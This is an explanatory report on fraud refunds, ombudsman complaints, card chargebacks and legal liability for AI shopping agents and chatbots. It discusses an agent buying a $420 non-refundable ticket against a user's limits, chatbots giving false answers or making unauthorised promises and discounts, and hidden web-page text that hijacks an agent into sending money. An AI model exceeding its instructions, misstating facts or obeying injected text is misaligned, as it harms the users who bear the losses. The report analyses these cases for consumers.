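The Financial Ombudsman Service received 30,428 fraud and scam complaints in the year to March 2026, 14% fewer than the year before (*Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026*, 2026). It attributes part of the fall to the refund scheme, because more victims now get their money back without complaining. Fewer referrals from paid representatives also contributed. The service says about 20,000 of the roughly 31,300 fraud and scam complaints it received in calendar year 2025 came from people who had authorised a payment, including by card.

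The service upheld 30% of complaints across all financial products in 2025/26, down from 34%. The rate for fraud complaints varies by bank. Eastern Eye's *Monzo wrongly rejected over 1,000 fraud complaints last year, data suggests* reports that customers won 34% of 3,372 cases against Monzo, a digital bank, the highest rate among major banks with many complaints. Credit Connect (2025) gives Monzo's rate as 41% for the first part of 2025, but for a narrower set of scam complaints.

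Customers seem to have done better before the refund scheme. FStech's *Fraud and scam complaints reach ‘highest ever’ level* gives April to June 2024 rates of 49% for APP cases under the old voluntary code and 36% for those outside it. Banks may now be making fewer mistakes, or the easiest cases may end in a refund before anyone complains.

Few people appeal. Frontier Economics found that most firms face one or two ombudsman complaints for every 100 scam claims, although four firms that never signed the voluntary code face between four and 13. According to the regulator's dashboard, banks reject about 31 of every 100 claims. If the ombudsman upholds a third of complaints, only 1% to 2% of rejected customers at most banks win. At that rate, rejecting a claim like the one in case A is cheaper for the bank than paying it, and would be until half of rejected customers won.

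So few cases reach the ombudsman that it can't be much of a financial deterrent, though this doesn't show that banks refuse claims to save money. Few cases may reach it partly because many victims don't know it exists. By the service's own figures, only 54% of the public had heard of it.

### How long it takes, and who brings the case

The ombudsman is much slower than the refund scheme. In 2025/26 it resolved 46% of cases within three months, up from 42% the year before, and 77% within six months. It is unclear whether the six-month figure improved, because the annual report puts the previous year's at 72% in its summary and 83% in its performance table. These figures exclude complaints about car finance commission, which legal disputes have delayed. They cover all other products, and the figures for fraud cases may well differ.

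The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) says it closed 51% of cases within three months in the latest quarter, April to June 2026, up from 46% a year earlier. But demand is likely to grow. Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026) gives a forecast 27% above the 2025/26 total.

Customers can complain for free, but some pay a claims management company or law firm to do it for a share of the award. If such a firm took a quarter of a £3,900 refund, the woman in Manchester would pay £975 for help with a form she could have filled in herself. A representative may be more useful in a large investment scam with dozens of payments.

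Since April 2025 the service has also charged these firms, and the fee is £250 for each case after the first ten in a year, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul*. The share of cases from paid representatives fell from 50% to 18%, according to the annual report, but this probably overstates the drop because the service couldn't reliably separate professionals from friends and relatives until July 2025. Representatives of every kind brought about 24% of cases in 2025/26. Professionals brought only 3% in April to June 2026.

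The fee seems to have discouraged weak cases. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* (2026) reports that the share of complaints that people withdrew or abandoned fell from 35% to 18%. The fee may also have discouraged some good cases, since a firm working for a share of the refund has little reason to pay £250 to pursue a £600 loss.

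### Reforms that could narrow the test

In September 2025 the service introduced standard questions to help caseworkers decide investment scam complaints consistently. In March 2026 it consulted with the FCA on adding a registration stage, so that only complete cases reach investigators, and on widening the grounds for dismissing complaints. It hoped to introduce both changes in the autumn.

Under the Financial Services and Markets Bill, the ombudsman would have to find that a firm had acted fairly if it had met its obligations under the relevant FCA rules, in line with their intended purpose. The ombudsman would also have to consult the FCA when a rule was ambiguous, and customers would face an absolute ten-year limit on complaints, with some exceptions.

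Firms argue that the present test gives ombudsmen too much discretion, so a bank can't know in advance what it must do. This is a reasonable complaint, particularly when a bank has followed a detailed rule. But that discretion also lets ombudsmen help victims whom the refund scheme excludes. In the Spanish version of case A, the bank would try to show that it had followed the FCA's rules on scams, and if it succeeded, the victim would lose.

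The argument would then be about what those rules require. Some are very general, such as the Consumer Duty, under which firms must deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the reforms don't settle how the Duty relates to the new test. It also sees the lack of a formal appeal against the ombudsman's decisions as a gap for firms.

### Why the courts help little

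The leading English case on authorised payments is Philipp v Barclays. In 2018 Fiona Philipp sent £700,000 from her Barclays account to accounts in the United Arab Emirates because a fraudster had convinced her and her husband that they were helping the authorities and protecting their savings. She sued Barclays for carrying out her instructions.

Her lawyers relied on the Quincecare duty, named after an earlier case. It requires a bank to hold off making a payment if it has reasonable grounds to believe the instruction is an attempt to defraud its customer. They argued that the duty should protect a customer whom a criminal had deceived into giving the instruction herself. The Court of Appeal thought the argument strong enough for a trial.

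In July 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mrs Philipp's argument that the Quincecare duty covered payments she had authorised herself. It held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions promptly. The Quincecare duty applies when someone acting for the customer, such as a company director, gives an instruction without real authority to do so. Mrs Philipp had the authority because the money was hers, and the bank did not have to question whether her decision was wise. The Court said that whether victims or banks should bear losses from this kind of fraud was a matter for regulators, the government and Parliament.

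Even a perfect clone of her son's voice would therefore not help the woman in case A, because she still gave the instruction, whatever her reason. The judgment does not affect her contractual right to a refund under the scheme, so it mainly hurts people whose payments the scheme does not cover, such as Mrs Philipp, who transferred her money abroad.

The Supreme Court held that one part of her claim needed a trial, namely that Barclays should have tried sooner to get the money back after it learned of the fraud. In 2025 the High Court refused to impose a similar duty on the receiving bank, in Santander v CCP Graduate School. Even if a sending bank owes such a duty, a victim would have to show that a faster response would have recovered some of the money, which is hard if the criminal emptied the account within minutes.

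The reasoning in Philipp may be more useful when an AI agent exceeds its limits. If software sends a payment its owner never allowed, the owner could argue by analogy that the bank should have stopped it, as it should stop one ordered by a dishonest director. But software is not a legal agent, and the bank would need some reason to suspect that the payment went beyond the owner's instructions, which a routine plane ticket purchase wouldn't provide.

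### Australia and the United States

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority works much like the British service. It decides what is fair, taking into account the law and good industry practice, and its decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. In most consumer disputes it can award up to A$631,500, far more than the A$8,000 at stake in case A.

The authority is under strain, though. Tchetchenian's *Complaints hit record highs as banking dominates case load* (2026) reports another year of more than 100,000 complaints. Tchetchenian's *AFCA reveals pressures behind banking and finance complaints surge* (2026) reports that the authority blames the growth in banking disputes on financial pressure on households and poor customer support. If banks handled complaints better, scam victims would wait less time.

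In the US, the CFPB sends a complaint to the company, which normally has 15 days to respond and up to 60 in harder cases. The bureau doesn't judge who is right and can't order a refund through this process. It can sue a company over a pattern of misconduct, but it dropped its case over Zelle. A complaint may still persuade a bank to reconsider, especially if the bank has misapplied Regulation E. It will help the woman in Chicago less, because her bank owes her nothing.

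The bureau has also become weaker. Congress cut the cap on its funding by almost half in July 2025, and its leadership tried to dismiss most of its staff that year. A customer who gets an unhelpful reply has to go to court or, if her contract requires it, to private arbitration.

### Decisions about AI

None of the three bodies appears to have published a decision that depended on a cloned voice, a faked video or an AI agent. The CFPB publishes complaints, not rulings. The British service publishes its ombudsmen's final decisions but not its investigators' findings, so there is no public reasoning for cases that end at the first stage. Some published decisions probably mention faked celebrity adverts as background to an investment scam, but the main question in those cases would still be what the bank should have noticed.

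Under that approach, a convincing voice clone could also weaken a victim's case. It makes her look less careless, as it does under the refund scheme, but it lets the bank argue that no warning would have stopped her, so its failure to intervene made no difference. Whether that argument succeeds may depend on what the bank should have asked her. A mother who is sure she has just spoken to her son might ignore a general warning about scams, but she would probably agree to ring him on his usual number.

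## When an AI agent spends the money: card disputes and bank terms

The man in case B asked for a refundable plane ticket under $150, but his AI agent bought a non-refundable one for $420 with his saved card. His best hopes are to cancel quickly with the airline or, if he has an eligible American Express card, to use a new protection against agent errors. The law on unauthorised payments will probably not help him, because he gave the agent his card. He also has no precedent to show his bank, because no ombudsman has published a ruling on an AI agent's mistake.

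### How a chargeback works

The cardholder first tells the card issuer what went wrong. The issuer may ask the seller for an explanation before doing anything else. Stanford University, which takes card payments, tells its departments to answer such requests with the invoice, proof of delivery and any correspondence with the buyer.

If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the issuer assigns the complaint to a category in the card network's rules and credits the customer. It then claims the money back through the seller's bank, which takes it from the seller. The seller can contest the claim with evidence. Shopify's *Responding to chargebacks and inquiries*, a guide for online shops, says the review usually takes 65 to 75 days. It also warns sellers that the customer's bank decides the outcome and may side with the customer even when the seller can prove delivery. If the two banks still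 disagree, the card network can arbitrate.

A chargeback is friendlier to the customer than a claim for a bank transfer, because the customer's bank usually has less to lose. A British bank that accepts a scam claim pays half of the refund, whereas the seller normally pays all of a chargeback. The exception is a payment that the buyer authenticated, for example by approving it in a banking app. *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), by Chargeflow, which sells dispute software to shops, explains that authentication can move the loss from a fraud claim to the bank that issued the card, which then has a reason to doubt its own customer.

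Sellers also have a reason to settle early. According to Chargeflow, Visa puts a seller in its monitoring programme in the US, Canada and the EU once fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 a month and 1.5% of its online card sales. A large airline near that threshold might well refund $420 to avoid one more dispute.

Contracts between banks and card networks govern chargebacks, so a chargeback gives the customer no legal right to the money. Customers have separate rights under American and British law, so a customer who loses a chargeback can still have a good legal claim.

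### Unauthorised, not as described, or only unwanted

If the man tells his bank he never agreed to the payment, the bank treats the claim as fraud. If he says the airline failed to supply what it promised, the bank treats it as a complaint that the purchase was not as described. If neither is true, he has a ticket he doesn't want, and only the airline's cancellation terms can help.

TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, a company newsletter, notes that neither of the two major card networks has a public dispute code for purchases by agents, so the cardholder has to fit his complaint into a category designed for something else. "Not as described" fits badly because the airline advertised a non-refundable fare at $420 and sold exactly that. The ticket didn't match his instructions, but the airline may never have seen them.

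If the airline's page had wrongly labelled the fare refundable, he would have a good case even though software read the page, because the airline would have failed to supply what it advertised. If the agent had instead bought a $148 refundable ticket for a 5 a.m. flight, it would have done what he asked. He would then have no grounds for a dispute, even if he hated the flight.

He does better to tell the bank from the start that an agent bought the ticket outside his limits. Saying only that he didn't make the purchase is true in a sense and would probably get him a quick credit, but it describes a theft. Once the airline or the agent's provider produced the record of his instructions, the bank would reverse the credit and might doubt his next claim.

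If he notices at once, he may not need the bank. US transport rules have long required airlines to hold a booking for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel within 24 hours for a full refund, if the flight is at least a week away. The rule is meant for bookings made directly with an airline, so he may have lost this right too if the agent used a travel website.

### The authority test for US credit cards

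Regulation Z, the federal rule that implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a customer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised if a person other than the cardholder uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder gets no benefit from it.

Actual authority is what the man permitted, which was a refundable ticket under $150. Implied authority covers steps he must have expected the agent to take, such as paying a booking fee. The $420 ticket looks unauthorised under both.

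The cardholder probably loses on apparent authority, which depends on what the airline could reasonably believe because of something he did. He saved a working card with a shopping agent and let it shop, and an airline that receives a valid card and the right passenger name has no reason to be suspicious.

A federal appeals court decided a similar dispute over a human agent in 1991, in Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation. A company let a pilot use its credit card to buy fuel for certain flights, but he also charged about $89,000 of fuel for other flights, which the company called unauthorised use. The court held the company liable because giving the pilot the card had given him apparent authority, regardless of what the company had privately told him.

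The man can try to distinguish his case by pointing out that the definition requires use by a "person", and software is not one. This argument is as likely to hurt him as to help, because the bank can reply that a program which isn't a person is only his tool, so he used the card himself. If he answers that the company running the agent is the person who used the card, his case again resembles the pilot's.

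He has a much better argument if the airline knew his limits. Some new payment systems for agents send the buyer's instructions to the seller with the order. An airline that receives "refundable, under $150" with an order for a $420 non-refundable ticket can hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent had permission. Sellers want these records to protect themselves, but this one would help the buyer.

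If he takes the flight, he benefits from the charge, so it no longer meets the definition of unauthorised use, though he might still complain about the price.

The procedure at least favours him during the dispute. He has 60 days from the statement to dispute the charge in writing, and the issuer must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. He can withhold the $420 until then. The issuer also has the burden of proving that the use was authorised.

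Regulation Z also lets him dispute a charge for goods or services that he didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. But "as agreed" refers to the deal with the seller, and the airline has kept its side.

### The authority test for US debit cards and bank accounts

If the agent used the man's debit card, Regulation E applies. Only actual authority counts under that rule, so what the airline believed no longer matters. But the rule also excludes from its protection payments made by anyone to whom the customer gave the means of access, which counts against him.

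Under the official commentary on the regulation, a customer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission given, until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Banks seem to have little reason to treat the company behind a shopping agent more strictly than a customer's relative.

According to Chargeflow, the payment processor Worldpay objects that Regulation E treats consent as yes or no and so does not cover an agent that buys something more expensive than the customer intended. The regulation's commentary does seem to cover this case, by making the customer pay, but it is unclear whether its rule for relatives and co-workers applies to software. Chargeflow notes that regulators had not yet applied these definitions to AI agents as of November 2026.

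With a debit card, the $420 has also already left the account, and the customer has to wait for a decision or a provisional credit. A customer who wants to stop an agent for good should notify the bank as well as delete the app, because under the commentary the notice is what ends the customer's liability.

### What British cardholders can claim

British banks will face the same questions. Visa (2026) announced in July that AI agents were making live purchases for cardholders at participating merchants across Europe. Suppose the man lives in Leeds, gave his agent a limit of £120, and finds that it has paid £330. The UK refund scheme does not cover his card payment.

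The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require the same next-day refund for unauthorised payments as the current EU rules. The bank will say that the customer consented, in the way the card terms allow, by giving the card to the agent. For credit cards, the related test under the Consumer Credit Act 1974 is whether whoever used the card was acting as the customer's agent or should be treated as one. A shopping agent fits that description fairly well, even though English law does not recognise software as an agent.

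A less familiar rule in the 2017 regulations may be more useful. It lets customers reclaim an authorised payment taken through the seller if they did not approve an exact amount and the sum was more than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to ask, and the bank then has ten business days to refund them or explain its refusal. The rule suits hotel and car hire bills, where the final amount is set later.

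Whether this rule helps the man in Leeds depends on when he authorised the payment. If he did so when he told the agent to spend up to £120, he never approved an exact amount, and £330 was far more than he could have expected. If the agent's click at the checkout counts as his own, he approved exactly £330. The rule predates shopping agents, and the question seems unsettled.

Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a British credit card issuer jointly liable with the seller for a breach of contract or a misrepresentation, if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. The issuer is liable for the full loss even if the customer paid only a deposit by card. But the airline in case B broke no promise, so the issuer shares no liability. Buying through a booking site can also break the link between customer, issuer and airline that Section 75 requires.

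If the airline had sold the fare as refundable and then refused a refund, Section 75 would work well, whether the customer or the agent made the booking. Section 75 might conceivably also apply to the agent itself. A customer who paid more than £100 for the agent by credit card could argue that its provider broke the contract and that the card issuer shares the liability. That would depend on the provider's terms, which the next section covers.

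### Visa's rule on registered agents

Visa has written rules for agents into its main rulebook. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, the rulebook went from covering agents indirectly to addressing them explicitly by April 2026. Under rule 4.1.23.10 of the 24 October 2026 edition, as summarised by Chargeflow, the cardholder is responsible for any action of a registered agent provider, as if the cardholder had made the payment.

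Neighbouring rules require the provider to get the cardholder's consent, check their identity, attach an expiry date to the instructions and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. The agent may make only purchases that meet the cardholder's criteria.

If the man's agent belongs to a registered provider, it broke that last rule when it spent $420. Visa can remove the provider from its programme, but that does not compensate him. He is still responsible for the purchase under rule 4.1.23.10, and the rulebook has no separate procedure for disputing it. Chargeflow notes that Visa does not explain how an issuer should weigh the rule when a customer complains.

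The rule has limits, however. Visa's rulebook binds the banks and companies in its network, and the man never signed it. An issuer can cite the rule when refusing a chargeback but can't use it to override Regulation Z. The rule also covers only registered providers. If his agent types a saved card number into the airline's website, the ordinary rules for online purchases apply and the airline normally bears the loss from a successful fraud claim. A customer whose agent has passed Visa's checks could therefore have a harder time with a chargeback than one whose agent has not.

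Card networks distinguish payments started by the customer from payments started by the seller, such as a monthly subscription. FBT Gibbons explains that a purchase an agent makes days or weeks after the customer's instruction fits neither group. A seller-started payment needs an earlier payment by the customer to the same seller, and the agent may have picked a shop the customer has never used. A customer-started payment is supposed to have a person present for the security check. In a dispute, that check often determines whether the seller or the card issuer pays for fraud.

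### American Express and errors by agents

American Express has gone furthest towards paying for agent errors. In April 2026 it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, and American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the first terms. The protection covers US credit cards that the company issues itself. The agent must be registered with American Express and must have sent it the purchase instructions that the customer authenticated. Eligible errors include any purchase that deviates from those instructions.

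Case B is close to the ideal claim because anyone can check whether the ticket was refundable and cost less than $150. The man would first have to try to return the ticket to the airline. If that failed, he could claim the whole $420 and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. He would probably get nothing if he had asked for the "best" flight, because under the terms, claims may fail when the instructions are subjective or impossible to verify.

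American Express said it would offer the protection "in the future", with full terms to follow, and reserved the right to change them. It has not explained whether the airline would ever have to repay the money. Chargeflow points out that American Express runs its own network and so could make such a promise on its own, whereas Visa and Mastercard would first have to persuade thousands of banks.

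Few people are likely to have made a claim so far. Fortune (2026) described purchases by agents as relatively limited when American Express made its announcement, and the company's new system did not connect to its first agent, ChatGPT Wallet, until November.

### What ChatGPT Wallet asks the buyer to approve

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment tool for the company's agents that requires a security check for every purchase. OpenAI launched the tool on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is available first in dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, for American adults who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro.

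The agent prepares the order on the shop's ordinary website. The user then reviews the purchase and approves it with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). The card network issues a substitute card number for the payment, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

According to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a Korean developer forum's account of the launch and its terms, that approval legally covers only the seller, items, amount, card and delivery details shown on the screen. The wallet must ask again if something important changes before payment. Sellers handle refunds and cancellations, and card issuers handle disputes. According to Chargeflow, OpenAI's terms allow the company to share wallet records, but it does not decide or fund refunds and chargebacks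 unless the law requires it to.

With this tool, the man in case B would see the $420 price on his phone before he paid, and would presumably refuse. He might still miss the refund condition, because the details that PyTorchKR lists include the item and the total but not the seller's cancellation terms. If the agent had found a non-refundable ticket for $140, he could easily approve it with his thumb before learning that he couldn't get a refund, and there would be a signed record of his agreeing to buy it.

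His approval could also undermine an American Express claim, depending on which instructions the agent sent to the company. If it sent his original request for a refundable ticket, the purchase deviated from those instructions. If it sent only what he approved on the screen, the purchase matched them, so there was no error to cover.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes with sellers, such as one over a defective item. The wallet takes only credit cards, so American users stay under Regulation Z and avoid the harsher exclusion in Regulation E. The receipt may show different last digits from the real card, so a buyer who searches for an order by card number may not find it.

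Users may not always have to approve every purchase. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods. Nobody would then review the $420 payment before the agent makes it, and case B would become possible again.

### What a signed mandate proves, and for whom

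Once the customer stops approving each payment, the mandate becomes the main evidence of what they wanted. In newer systems, the customer's device digitally signs the instructions in the mandate with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since.

According to Chargeflow, Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses separate mandates for the purchase details and the amount. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, published a draft in September 2026 that would add a shared place to store customers' approvals. Neither document determines who pays when something goes wrong.

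Sellers need these records because orders placed by agents lack the usual evidence. In an ordinary dispute, a shop can show that the order came from the customer's laptop after twenty minutes of browsing. An agent's order may show only the network address of the company that runs the agent. A mandate for a $420 ticket would supply the missing evidence and defeat a customer's false denial of the purchase.

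The man can use the same kind of record against his bank or the agent's provider. A signed limit of $150 proves that the agent exceeded its instructions, which is most of what he has to show under the American Express terms. It helps him much less in a Regulation Z claim unless the airline also saw the limit, because a private instruction does not remove apparent authority.

A signed instruction can still be ambiguous. "Under $150" might or might not include tax. In OpenAI's launch video, which PyTorchKR describes, a gift set priced at $59.97 came to $66.30 at checkout. "Refundable" might mean cash or only a voucher. A careful customer would write something like "at most $150 including taxes and fees, refundable in cash to my card; if there is no such fare, buy nothing and ask me".

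A signature doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. TinyFish observes that Visa's requirements preserve the instructions and the order but not the reasoning in between. An issuer doesn't need that reasoning to decide whether the ticket matched the mandate, but it matters a good deal if the cardholder sues the provider and has to show that the agent worked badly.

He also shouldn't rely on the provider to keep the record. Visa order confirmations must be kept for at least 120 days, which is long enough for an ordinary chargeback but not for a lawsuit a year later, so he should save his instructions, the confirmation and the fare conditions on the day he notices the mistake.

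### Who ends up paying for the $420 ticket

The table assumes that the airline described its fare correctly, that it never saw the man's instructions, and that he has not flown.

| Route | Out of pocket first | Probably bears the loss | Record that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels with the airline within 24 hours, where the rule applies | The man, briefly | Nobody, though the airline loses the sale | Time of booking and date of flight |
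| Tells a US credit card issuer that the charge was unauthorised | The issuer, while he withholds payment | The man | What he gave the agent and what the airline knew |
| Disputes the ticket as not as described | The airline, once the issuer claims the money | The man | The airline's fare page |
| Disputes a US debit card payment as unauthorised | The man, until any provisional credit | The man | His permission to the agent and any notice ending it |
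| Claims under Section 75 on a British credit card | The man | The man | The airline's fare conditions |
| Claims under Amex Agent Purchase Protection, as announced | The man, while he tries to return the ticket | American Express | The instructions that the agent sent to American Express |
| Approved the $420 himself in ChatGPT Wallet | The man | The man | The approval screen |

The customer bears the loss on most of these routes, even though nobody disputes that the agent got it wrong. Card disputes deal with the customer's relationship with the seller or a thief, and the company that made the mistake is neither. Only the American Express terms address his complaint, that the agent didn't do what he told it to do.

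### Agents inside bank accounts

An agent that can log in to a bank account can do more damage than one with a card. Suppose a customer in Ohio tells an agent to send her landlord $180 for a repair, and it sends $1,800 to a former landlord with a similar name. She can't request a chargeback because she didn't pay by card, and there is no merchant to give her a refund. She has to ask the recipient to return the money or persuade her bank that it should never have made the transfer.

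American banks have started to address this in their terms. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported on 24 November that Wells Fargo was telling customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. A term like that lets the bank treat the agent's instruction as the customer's own, and so treat the $1,800 transfer as one the woman in Ohio made herself.

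Companies that supply agents are also moving towards holding users responsible. OpenAI added a section on dots to its service terms in the autumn of 2026. According to a machine-generated summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, users are liable for their agents' transactions and are expected to set limits and monitor what the agents do. A customer who uses a dot with a Visa card and a Wells Fargo account could therefore find that the supplier, the card network and the bank all hold her responsible.

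The banks have good reasons for their position. The bank sees a valid login and a properly formed instruction. It can't see the conversation where the customer asked for something else, it didn't choose the agent, and it can't test every program a customer might connect. If banks had to refund every transfer that a customer said an agent got wrong, customers could keep the transfers that turned out well and get refunds for those that didn't, and banks would struggle to tell honest mistakes from invented ones.

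However, terms can't remove statutory rights. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights under the Act, and it puts the burden on the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. A bank can't treat a theft as an authorised payment by writing in its terms that everything an agent does counts as the customer's act. British payment firms can't contract out of the Payment Services Regulations with consumers either.

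How much this helps depends on what happened. The woman in Ohio gains little because the bank's term mostly restates the law in her case. She gave the agent access, and Regulation E already excludes most transfers made by someone the account holder has given access.

It would matter more if a criminal had hijacked her agent. Criminals can hide text in a web page or an email that an agent follows as if its owner had written it. Suppose hidden text on a recipe site makes her agent send $900 to a stranger. She can argue that the criminal started the transfer and had no authority from her. She can also argue that the official commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief gets the means of access by fraud. The bank can answer that the agent had her password and made the payment, and that the criminal never had the password.

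Her argument seems the stronger one, because the rule is meant to protect customers from transfers that a thief causes. She did not choose to pay him, and she was not the person he fooled. Still, a court could read the words about giving someone access literally, and the bank's term would encourage that reading. The term may have its greatest effect before a dispute reaches court, by persuading customers with good claims that making them is pointless.

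British customers may have an advantage if the agent pays through an authorised payment initiation firm, a company legally allowed to send payment instructions to a customer's bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment first, and can then recover the money from the initiation firm if that firm was at fault. The customer would still have to establish that a transfer outside her instructions was unauthorised.

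Chargeflow reports that, as of November 2026, no government had passed a law on liability for purchases that agents make on their own. The closest proposal is the European Commission's draft Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November. Under Article 26, a consumer would choose when first using an agent whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet set conditions such as a maximum price, or none. The draft does not allocate the cost of a wrong purchase, but a customer who chose to confirm every contract would have a clear record that she never agreed to one her agent made without asking.

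## Claims against the business that used the AI and the company that built it

The man in case B has his strongest complaint against the company whose agent ignored his instructions. Card disputes rarely reach that company, so he would have to claim against it directly, under consumer, contract or negligence law. Courts have begun to hold businesses responsible for false statements by chatbots on their own websites, and in a Canadian case the customer got money. Claims against the developer of the underlying system are much harder. If the only harm is lost money, the EU's new product liability rules do not apply.

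### A chatbot's promise of a refund

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the reply also linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept requests after the trip.

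Moffatt bought flights there and back for C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem, but it still did not pay.

Air Canada told the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Many retellings attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

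Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground, so Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. The customer has to prove five things, and he found them all:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
- The chatbot's statement was misleading, as the airline's own web page showed.
- The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
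- Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.
- The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada also pointed to its contract terms but didn't supply the relevant part, so that defence failed for lack of proof.

Rivers worked out that the two flights would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate, including taxes and charges. He awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02.

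The decision does not bind other courts. The legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and thought its analysis of the problem superficial. Air Canada also defended itself badly, and a company that produced its terms and showed how it had tested its chatbot might do better. Even so, lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect courts, at least initially, to put the risk of new AI tools on the companies that use them, particularly in disputes with consumers.

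Moffatt would help the man in case B if the airline's own chatbot had told him that the $420 ticket was refundable. But the airline described the fare correctly, and the mistake came from an agent that another company supplied.

### Later rulings on what chatbots say

In May 2026 a German court went further than the Canadian tribunal. Aesthetify is a beauty clinic company run by two doctors who appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. A user asked its website's chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment, although neither has that qualification. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a regional consumer organisation, sued the company in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm.

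Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that a contractor had built it and trained it only on the clinic's own texts, which contained no such error. The court said the clinic had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for it, as it showed by easily fixing the fault after the complaint. The court treated the answers as the clinic's own commercial conduct, so, unlike Rivers, it did not have to find carelessness. It added that a careful operator would in any case have expected patients to ask about qualifications.

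The clinic also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told. The court disagreed, saying that many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer errors than people. It did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with leading questions.

The court banned the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for repeating them, and awarded the consumer organisation €260 for the cost of its warning letter. No patient received any money. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the case as not final in June.

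A Munich court applied similar reasoning to Google, which both builds and runs its AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the court treated the AI summaries in Google's search results as the company's own words and held it liable for false claims in them.

The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable US decision by June 2026. The nearest may be a claim against the newsletter platform Substack, described in The Volokh Conspiracy (2024). A user called Smith sued because Substack's chatbot had said the company would respond to complaints. Smith invoked promissory estoppel, a rule that can enforce a promise without a contract if someone relied on it. The court rejected the claim because the chatbot had not said how or when Substack would respond, so nobody could tell when the company had broken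 the promise. A promise like the one to Moffatt, with a 90-day window and a form, is much more definite.

A customer must also have reasonably believed that the company meant what its chatbot said. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a shop's chatbot that offered a customer an 80% discount and generated a code for it. The shop refused to honour the code, cancelled the order and returned the deposit. That customer would have had a weaker case than Moffatt, who asked an ordinary question and got a plausible answer.

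The clearest ruling against a user comes from China. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university for his sibling's application and got the wrong location for its main campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

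The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains the reasoning. The court held that AI cannot make a legally binding promise of its own, and it found no evidence that the developer had meant to make one through the chatbot. It classed the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to prove that the developer was at fault. He could not, because the developer had displayed prominent warnings and used industry-standard accuracy measures. He had also suffered no real loss.

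The Chinese and German courts disagree about whether people can reasonably rely on a chatbot, but the different results probably have more to do with differences between the chatbots. Air Canada's and Aesthetify's chatbots answered questions about the companies' own businesses, so the companies could have checked the answers. The chatbot in Liang's case answered questions about anything, and its developer could not check every reply. A shopping agent is general-purpose too, but its provider can easily build a check that compares the checkout price with the user's limit. Case B therefore looks more like Moffatt than like Liang's case, as long as the court focuses on the purchase and not on the underlying model.

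### British law when an agent does the buying

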